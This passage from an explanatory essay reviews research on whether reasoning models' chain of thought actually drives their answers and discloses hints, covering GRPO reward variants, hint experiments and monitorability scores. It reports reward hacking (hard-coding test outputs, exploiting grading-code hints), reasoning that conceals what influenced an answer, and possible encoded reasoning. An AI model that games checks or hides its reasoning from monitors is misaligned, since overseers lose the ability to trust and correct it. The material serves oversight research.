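Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the reference model gives their answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. The cap reduces the first to 0.95, so the average is 0.6875 and the threshold is 0.6775. The first two responses are above the threshold and earn the bonus. If all eight responses have the right format, the format reward cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average reward, and the rest works out as follows.

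| Response | Reward | Advantage with the bonus | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, probability 0.97 or 0.90 | 1.5 | +1.35 | +1.00 |
| Correct, probability 0.60 or 0.30 | 1.0 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Wrong (four responses) | 0 | −0.96 | −1.00 |

A correct answer that contradicts its reasoning still has a positive advantage here, so the bonus weakens the reinforcement of such responses but doesn't reverse it. The bonus has a larger effect when all eight answers are correct. The model learns nothing from them under plain GRPO, but with the bonus, if four pass the threshold, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The bonus can therefore keep training the model's reasoning on questions it already answers correctly.

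Chen and colleagues compared several versions of the training.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar kitchens | Accuracy, new tasks and places | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Reference model answers from the reasoning | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

The researchers report that GRPO-CARE improves consistency by 24.5 percentage points, but about half of that improvement comes from dropping the penalty. The bonus raised consistency by about 12 points and accuracy by about 2. The version in the third row rewarded the model when the reference model, given the reasoning, wrote the right answer. Its responses were the most consistent but less accurate than GRPO-CARE's, which the researchers attribute to the randomness of sampling a new answer each time.

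Huang and colleagues turned their shuffling test into a reward. After the model answers, it is given the same question with the options reordered, along with its original reasoning, and answers again. It gets the largest bonus if it picks the right option both times. This raised judged consistency to 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU, slightly above the levels before GRPO. Accuracy rose to 71.5% and 65.6%. After a shuffle, the model kept to the same option 74.6% of the time on MMVU, but still less than a third of the time on the other two sets of video questions.

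For the two-option task, Wang and colleagues gave one point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the critique matched the human one closely enough. A wrong verdict earned nothing, regardless of the critique. Two distilled DeepSeek models became more accurate with this reward than with outcome reward alone, and the advantage was steady after about 70 training steps. Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained a separate model to predict the bonus where no human critique existed, and this worked about as well. This reward makes the reasoning more correct as well as more consistent, but only because people have supplied correct reasoning for comparison.

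In all these cases, agreement and accuracy improved together, so consistency needn't reduce accuracy. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that the models learned to reach their answers by reasoning, because a model can make its reasoning agree with its answer by ending with a statement of that answer, such as "so the next action is to turn off the tap". The judge will then find no contradiction, and the reference model will give the answer a high probability, whatever the earlier steps were. Shuffling the options detects a model that restates only the option's letter, but not one that restates its content.

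The reference model in *GRPO-CARE* also receives the question and the video, so on an easy question it may give the right answer a high probability after almost any reasoning. Yu and colleagues' added sufficiency reward is stricter because they first remove the model's answer from the reasoning.

If the model copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning, changing that line will change the answer, so the answer does rely on the reasoning in one sense. But the model may have chosen the answer at any point before that line, as it seems to have done in the loan experiment.

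Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when its answer depends on individual steps. Their main result is a training reward of −0.13, compared with −0.34 for two other methods. This is weak evidence, because a higher training reward doesn't show whether the finished model was accurate or depended more on its reasoning when tested another way. The aim is also questionable, because a model that checks its work by a second method can lose any one step and still answer correctly. Rewarding it for making every step necessary would discourage checking.

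### Hiding the question from the answer

Instead of rewarding agreement, developers can stop the model from going straight from the question to the answer. Viteri, Chatain and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train one copy of a model to read the question and write the reasoning. A second copy, whose weights never change, sees only the reasoning and has to predict the answer. The reward compares the new reasoning with what the untrained model would have written:

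reward = ln P(correct answer | new reasoning) − ln P(correct answer | original reasoning)

If the second copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after the new reasoning and 0.2 after the original, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. Reasoning that leaves out something the second copy needs gets a lower reward, even if the model that wrote it had the correct answer.

With Llama 3.1 8B and up to 150 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 35.9% to 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1% in three runs. Some of that gain probably came from the model learning to fit everything the reader needed into the text. The text also changed on sums of 15 numbers. Before training, Mistral 7B listed the numbers and stated a total. After training, it added them one at a time, writing that 6 + 89 = 95 and then that 95 + 38 = 133.

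Viteri and colleagues also damaged the reasoning by deleting characters, replacing them at random or cutting off the beginning. The same damage reduced prediction accuracy more for the trained model's reasoning than for the original reasoning, as one would expect if the trained reasoning carries more of the information needed for the answer.

This method ensures that the answer depends on the text, but it doesn't make the model write any steps. A model that can work out 17 × 24 in a single pass could write "408" and earn full marks. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument strictly requires the reasoning to be shorter than the text it predicts, so that the reasoning can't just be a copy of the answer. Only one of their experiments, which uses 50 tokens of reasoning to help predict the next 100 tokens of a Wikipedia article, meets that condition. In the others, they rely on the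 model finding it hard to produce the answer without working it out first. In the addition experiment, up to 90% of the trained model's reasoning included the correct answer word for word.

Even under this restriction, how useful the text is depends on whether the model needs to reason. The easiest way to give the reader the right total for a hard sum is to write out the addition. When the sum is easy, the model writes only the total, and the final output then depends completely on text that doesn't explain how the model reached the answer.

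The guarantee also applies only while the question stays hidden. If a developer later lets the model see both the question and its reasoning when it answers, as is usual, the model could again answer from the question without relying on its reasoning.

### Changing what the model learns from

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the question visible when the model answers, but change how it learns. The model writes its responses and earns its rewards exactly as in ordinary GRPO. The four methods they tested differ only in how they update its weights:

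- The update mask calculates the update as if the answer could not draw on the prompt through attention.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone but blocks the learning signal from strengthening attention between the answer and the prompt.
- The CoT gradient lets only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that the prompt is a less dependable source.

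In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, solved arithmetic problems with a note in the prompt that "a Stanford professor guessed" a certain answer. The guess was right 75% of the time, so outcome reward favoured copying it unless the model's own arithmetic was more accurate than that. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, and its reasoning seldom mentioned the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear in the reasoning much more often. With the CoT gradient, the model was also considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

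To test whether the answer depended more on the prompt or the reasoning, the researchers changed the guessed number in one or the other and measured the effect on the answer. Under ordinary GRPO, the prompt became more influential than the reasoning as training went on. With the two masks and the CoT gradient, the reasoning remained at least about as influential as the prompt. This is better evidence than mentions of the number alone, since a model could mention the number in its reasoning but still take it straight from the prompt when answering.

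In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It soon passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of the hidden tests, because it often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Under ordinary GRPO, its reasoning almost never revealed this. The reasoning revealed it far more often with the CoT gradient, the update mask or FACT, while the gradient mask made little difference, but none of these methods stopped the cheating.

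Those gains also carried over to a kind of hint that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems and then tested it with wrong hints. The CoT gradient did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints, and the models trained with and without it followed wrong hints about equally often. When the model trained without the gradient followed a hint, its reasoning became less likely to show this as training progressed. With the gradient, the hinted value appeared in the reasoning in about 90% of such cases, and the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady.

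A model can include a hinted value in its reasoning without acknowledging that it came from a hint. The 90% is therefore mainly evidence that the reasoning supports the answer, while the steadier rate of acknowledgement is the evidence of how often the model discloses the hint. Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints, covered in the next section, raises the same issue.

In the paper's check of its own measures, these properties did not rise together. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, compared with 54.3% for a distilled DeepSeek model. Yet hiding the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than it changed the DeepSeek model's. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that hiding the reasoning is an unreliable test of whether a model depends on it. It could also mean that Qwen relied less on its written reasoning, even though it acknowledged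 hints more often.

### Whether a person could read the steps

Forcing a model to pass information through its reasoning creates a risk that ordinary outcome reward does not. If the answer can depend only on the reasoning text, training strongly rewards the model for putting information there in any form that works, including a code.

Markovian training offers some protection against a private code, because the copy of the model that reads the reasoning never changes and so can't learn the code along with the writer. The writer could still find wording that makes that particular reader produce the right answer. Viteri and colleagues tested for this by giving the reasoning to other models. It helped those models predict the answer too, which an idiosyncratic code probably would not have done.

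Jia and colleagues' methods lack that protection, since the same model writes and reads the reasoning, and it changes during training. They did measure a separate model's uncertainty about the answer after it read only the reasoning, and their methods generally reduced that uncertainty compared with ordinary GRPO. But the uncertainty would also be low if the text merely stated the answer. A stricter test would be to delete every statement of the answer and ask a person to work it out from the remaining steps.

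## Whether the habit carries over to tasks that do not need the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely on hard mathematics and programming problems, but users also ask these models many questions that the models could answer directly. On such questions q − b is close to zero, so outcome reward puts almost no pressure on a model to follow its written steps. The model would follow them only if a habit formed on hard problems carried over.

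In 2025, Anthropic tested a more ambitious version of this idea. Its researchers expected that training a model on hard problems would make it use its reasoning more, and that this would make it more likely to mention what had influenced its answers. They measured only whether the model mentioned these influences, not whether it used its reasoning more.

### Anthropic's outcome-training experiment

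"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint. One hint reported a Stanford professor's view, another hid the answer in fake metadata, and another told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model used it, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

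They then trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome reward on difficult mathematics and programming problems. Disclosure of the hint soon rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on the other, relative to where it started. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training didn't raise it further. These figures imply starting rates between 12% and 20%, so the model came to disclose the hint in only about 6 to 11 more cases out of every 100.

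The early rise suggests some carryover, since training rewarded the model for solving other problems, not for mentioning hints. The plateau is harder to interpret. Training may have stopped increasing the model's use of its reasoning on these questions, or the model may have relied on its reasoning more without naming the hint. Another possible explanation is Biddulph's suggestion that explicit and implicit solutions compete.

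Anthropic notes that these questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid revealing how it really reached its answer. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that training on hard problems does little to increase disclosure on easier ones, but much weaker evidence about whether answers follow from the reasoning on the hard problems themselves.

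### Rewarding the model for using a wrong hint

In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for giving that answer. One hint was a snippet of grading code. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

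The earlier calculation predicts that the model would exploit the hints. Copying the hint earned the reward almost every time, while working out the true answer earned nothing. As in the loan experiment, the model did not need its reasoning, and the reward gave it no reason to mention the hint.

The low disclosure rate covers two kinds of response. Often the model made up a justification for the wrong answer. Anthropic's example is a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint that points to fish. If the model argues at length that fish increases the risk and then answers "fish", the argument is false and conceals the hint, but it supports the answer.

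In other responses, the model reasoned towards the factually correct option and then abruptly switched to the hinted one without giving a reason. The argument in these responses doesn't support the answer, even if the last line of the reasoning states that answer. Both kinds of response count as failures to disclose, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how often the argument failed to support the answer.

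### Reasoning that omits the hint but still affects the answer

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry the hint's influence. They first reproduced the usual result on three small chat models. In at least 80% of cases where a hint changed the answer, an AI judge found no mention of the hint in the reasoning.

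They then separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. Let x′ be the same question with a hint and c′ the reasoning the model writes after seeing the hint. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = P(x′, c) − P(x, c)

indirect effect = P(x, c′) − P(x, c)

Experimenters measure the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out and swapping in the reasoning the model wrote when it could see the hint. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 at first, 0.35 with only the hint added, and 0.40 with only the reasoning swapped. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.30. If the reasoning had no influence on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

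For the professor hint, the indirect effect through the reasoning was statistically distinguishable from zero for every small model on every task. Metadata that stated the answer mostly influenced answers directly, while a subtler hint, black squares marking the correct options in worked examples, mostly influenced them through the reasoning. But when Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, saw the metadata, the reasoning it wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

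This is close to a test of whether the reasoning supports the answer, because the model sees the reasoning without the hint and still moves towards the hinted answer. But the same model wrote the reasoning, so it may be responding to wording that would mean nothing to another reader.

The AI judge was also poor at spotting mentions of hints. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings didn't change.

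They also argue that many omissions are due to incomplete reporting. When they sampled Gemma-3-4B repeatedly with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses disclosed it was close to 90%. But that figure is what we would expect if each response had a 13% chance of disclosing the hint, in which case someone who reads a single response would usually not learn about it.

Some omissions don't matter to a reader. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that someone can follow a long multiplication even if it skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. Leaving out a hint that decided the answer is more serious, because a reader can't fill it in from general knowledge.

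### How much the rates depend on the test

Disclosure rates vary widely with the hint and the judge. Young (*Lie to Me*, 2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Overall disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relationship with model size. The table gives the rate for each kind of text hint, counting only cases where the hint changed the answer.

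| What the hint told the model | Disclosed in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata listed this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% |

R1 disclosed hints in 74.8% of cases here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of R1 and a more generous judge could explain the difference. The choice of judge clearly affects the rate, since scoring the same responses with another automated method raised the average over all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%.

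An informal replication of Anthropic's test also found a much higher rate for R1. When the researchers had an older Claude model judge the same transcripts, the rate fell close to Anthropic's original figure. So Anthropic's 28% and 20% shouldn't be taken as a general limit on what outcome-trained models disclose. The change during a single training run is better evidence because it is measured with the same hints and judge.

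All 30 models in the replication disclosed correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some models may have solved the question on a second try without using the hint, but the median gap was still 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes solve unaided. This may be because a convincing argument is easier to write for a correct answer, so the model can more easily justify it without mentioning the hint. If so, disclosure would be lowest where the reasoning best supports the answer.

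### Training on different subjects

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined how disclosure changes with the training data. They used GRPO to train two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for 800 steps, and rewarded only accuracy and format. They trained separate copies on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following or a mixture of these. Instruction-following tasks require a response to meet explicit constraints in the prompt.

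To measure the result, they had another model read the reasoning and judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score, which they call monitorability, is

score = share of influenced answers identified × share of uninfluenced answers identified

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that identifies 80% of influenced answers and 70% of the others scores 0.56. The table shows how the score changed, averaged over both models.

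| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The pattern resembles Anthropic's, with an early rise followed by little improvement. Part of the contrast between early and later gains may be noise, because the first column uses the highest score in the first 300 steps, which chance will tend to inflate, and the second column measures later progress from that peak.

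Guan and colleagues found that noise had produced an apparent drop in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs. This happened on a test that gave the model an incentive to answer badly on purpose. By then, the intervention had almost stopped affecting the model, but random variation made it look effective on many questions. The researchers now use some of the samples to select questions that show a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. After about step 600, too few questions qualified to give a reliable result.

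The evidence for an effect of instruction-following data is stronger. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other subjects and then for 600 more on instruction following alone. The best average score was 0.639 for Qwen and 0.566 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for copies trained on everything except instruction following. However, training the DeepSeek model only on instruction following substantially reduced its accuracy on other tasks. Across all the training runs, accuracy and monitorability were only weakly and inconsistently related, so better reasoning alone doesn't make models more open about hints.

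### Attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues found that as monitorability rose, the models' reasoning and answers both attended more to the prompt, and the answers often attended less to the reasoning. If greater use of the reasoning explained the gains, one might expect the answers to attend more to it.

This could explain why instruction following helped. A model that has learned to check the prompt for constraints may also notice a hint there and write it down. Xiong and colleagues caution that a model could score well by paying close attention to the prompt even if its reasoning has little effect on its answer.

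Attention is only indirect evidence, however, and their other test gave different results. They changed the conclusion at the end of a piece of reasoning and checked whether the answer changed too. When Qwen's monitorability was higher, its answers generally followed the reasoning more closely in this test. The DeepSeek model showed the same relationship in mathematics, but results varied more elsewhere. Greater reliance on the reasoning may therefore explain some of Qwen's gains, although a model can pass this test by copying the last line without using any of the earlier steps.

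### When the problems are too hard

Xiong and colleagues found that training the DeepSeek model on easier mathematics problems led to higher monitorability than training it on harder ones, although Anthropic's hypothesis might imply that the hardest problems would be the most useful. They sorted the problems by how often the model solved them in 16 attempts. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on problems it usually solved and 0.21 after training on those it usually failed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model found too few correct solutions to the harder problems for training to reinforce, as happened with the hardest systems of equations in the experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues.

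Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions. It fell as logic puzzles grew larger, and it was lower on GPQA than on easier science questions from MMLU. Anthropic likewise found less disclosure on harder questions.

These results may reflect questions that were too hard for the model even with written reasoning, so they don't necessarily contradict the idea that models disclose more when they need their reasoning. On such questions, the model's own reasoning is seldom right and a hint may be the best information it has. Jia and Mu's finding that inserted errors spread more on harder tasks fits this explanation. The best test would be a task that the model can solve only with written steps, which a harder benchmark doesn't guarantee.

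Longer reasoning didn't help either. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. This is consistent with Feron and a co-author's length-penalty experiment, where models that learned to write less cited hints as reasons more often.

### Why reasoning on easy questions sounds plausible

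Even when a model could answer directly, it usually writes something that looks like a derivation. In one online discussion, a participant asked why this would happen if the answer doesn't depend on the text, and suggested that the model was generalising from tasks where it did need the reasoning. One of the post's authors agreed. On those tasks, plausible reasoning tends to work, so training reinforces it, and nothing specifically trains the model to stop writing it on easy tasks.

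The first participant wasn't convinced this was the whole explanation. When reasoning is unfaithful, what sounds plausible differs from what is likely to be productive, and models generally write what sounds plausible. They cited work by Karvonen and Marks on racial and gender bias, in which models gave reasonable-sounding explanations that didn't mention the bias affecting their decisions.

The objection shows that a model can keep writing out steps without the reliance on them that first made them useful. On hard problems, it might learn both to write orderly steps and to take its answer from them. On an easy question, it could still write the steps but answer from the prompt, without losing any reward.

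The exchange also included a defence of reasoning that rarely changes the answer. A model may have a correct hunch and use its reasoning to check it. The check is useful even if it changes the answer on only 1% to 10% of similar questions, but an experiment that removes the reasoning from a few easy questions could well miss this effect. A model could therefore rely little on its reasoning on average and still benefit from it when its first guess is wrong.

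### Tests on frontier models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that included no instruction to hide reasoning. In some tests, the experimenters changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and a second model (the monitor) read Astra's reasoning to judge whether the change had affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra had taken or some property of its output, such as an attempt to cheat on a programming task.

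Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the difference narrowed for longer texts and largely disappeared on several tests. OpenAI attributes the decline partly to a reduced "propensity and necessity" for putting reasoning into words, which fits Astra's much greater ability to answer directly. But the two finished models may differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of outcome reward.

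On two tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The experimenters' change shifted its answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave a justification that seemed independent of the change. OpenAI didn't alter the justification to see whether the answer depended on it.

On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. How open a model seems can therefore depend on whether researchers check its reasoning or its final answers. In the informal replication of Anthropic's test, the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely disclosed them, but the researchers could read only summaries of the models' reasoning.

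In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They recommend reporting hint tests alongside tests that alter or paraphrase the reasoning, but none of the three companies reported the full set of these tests. Davies and Bearman also want developers to publish results from before and after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.
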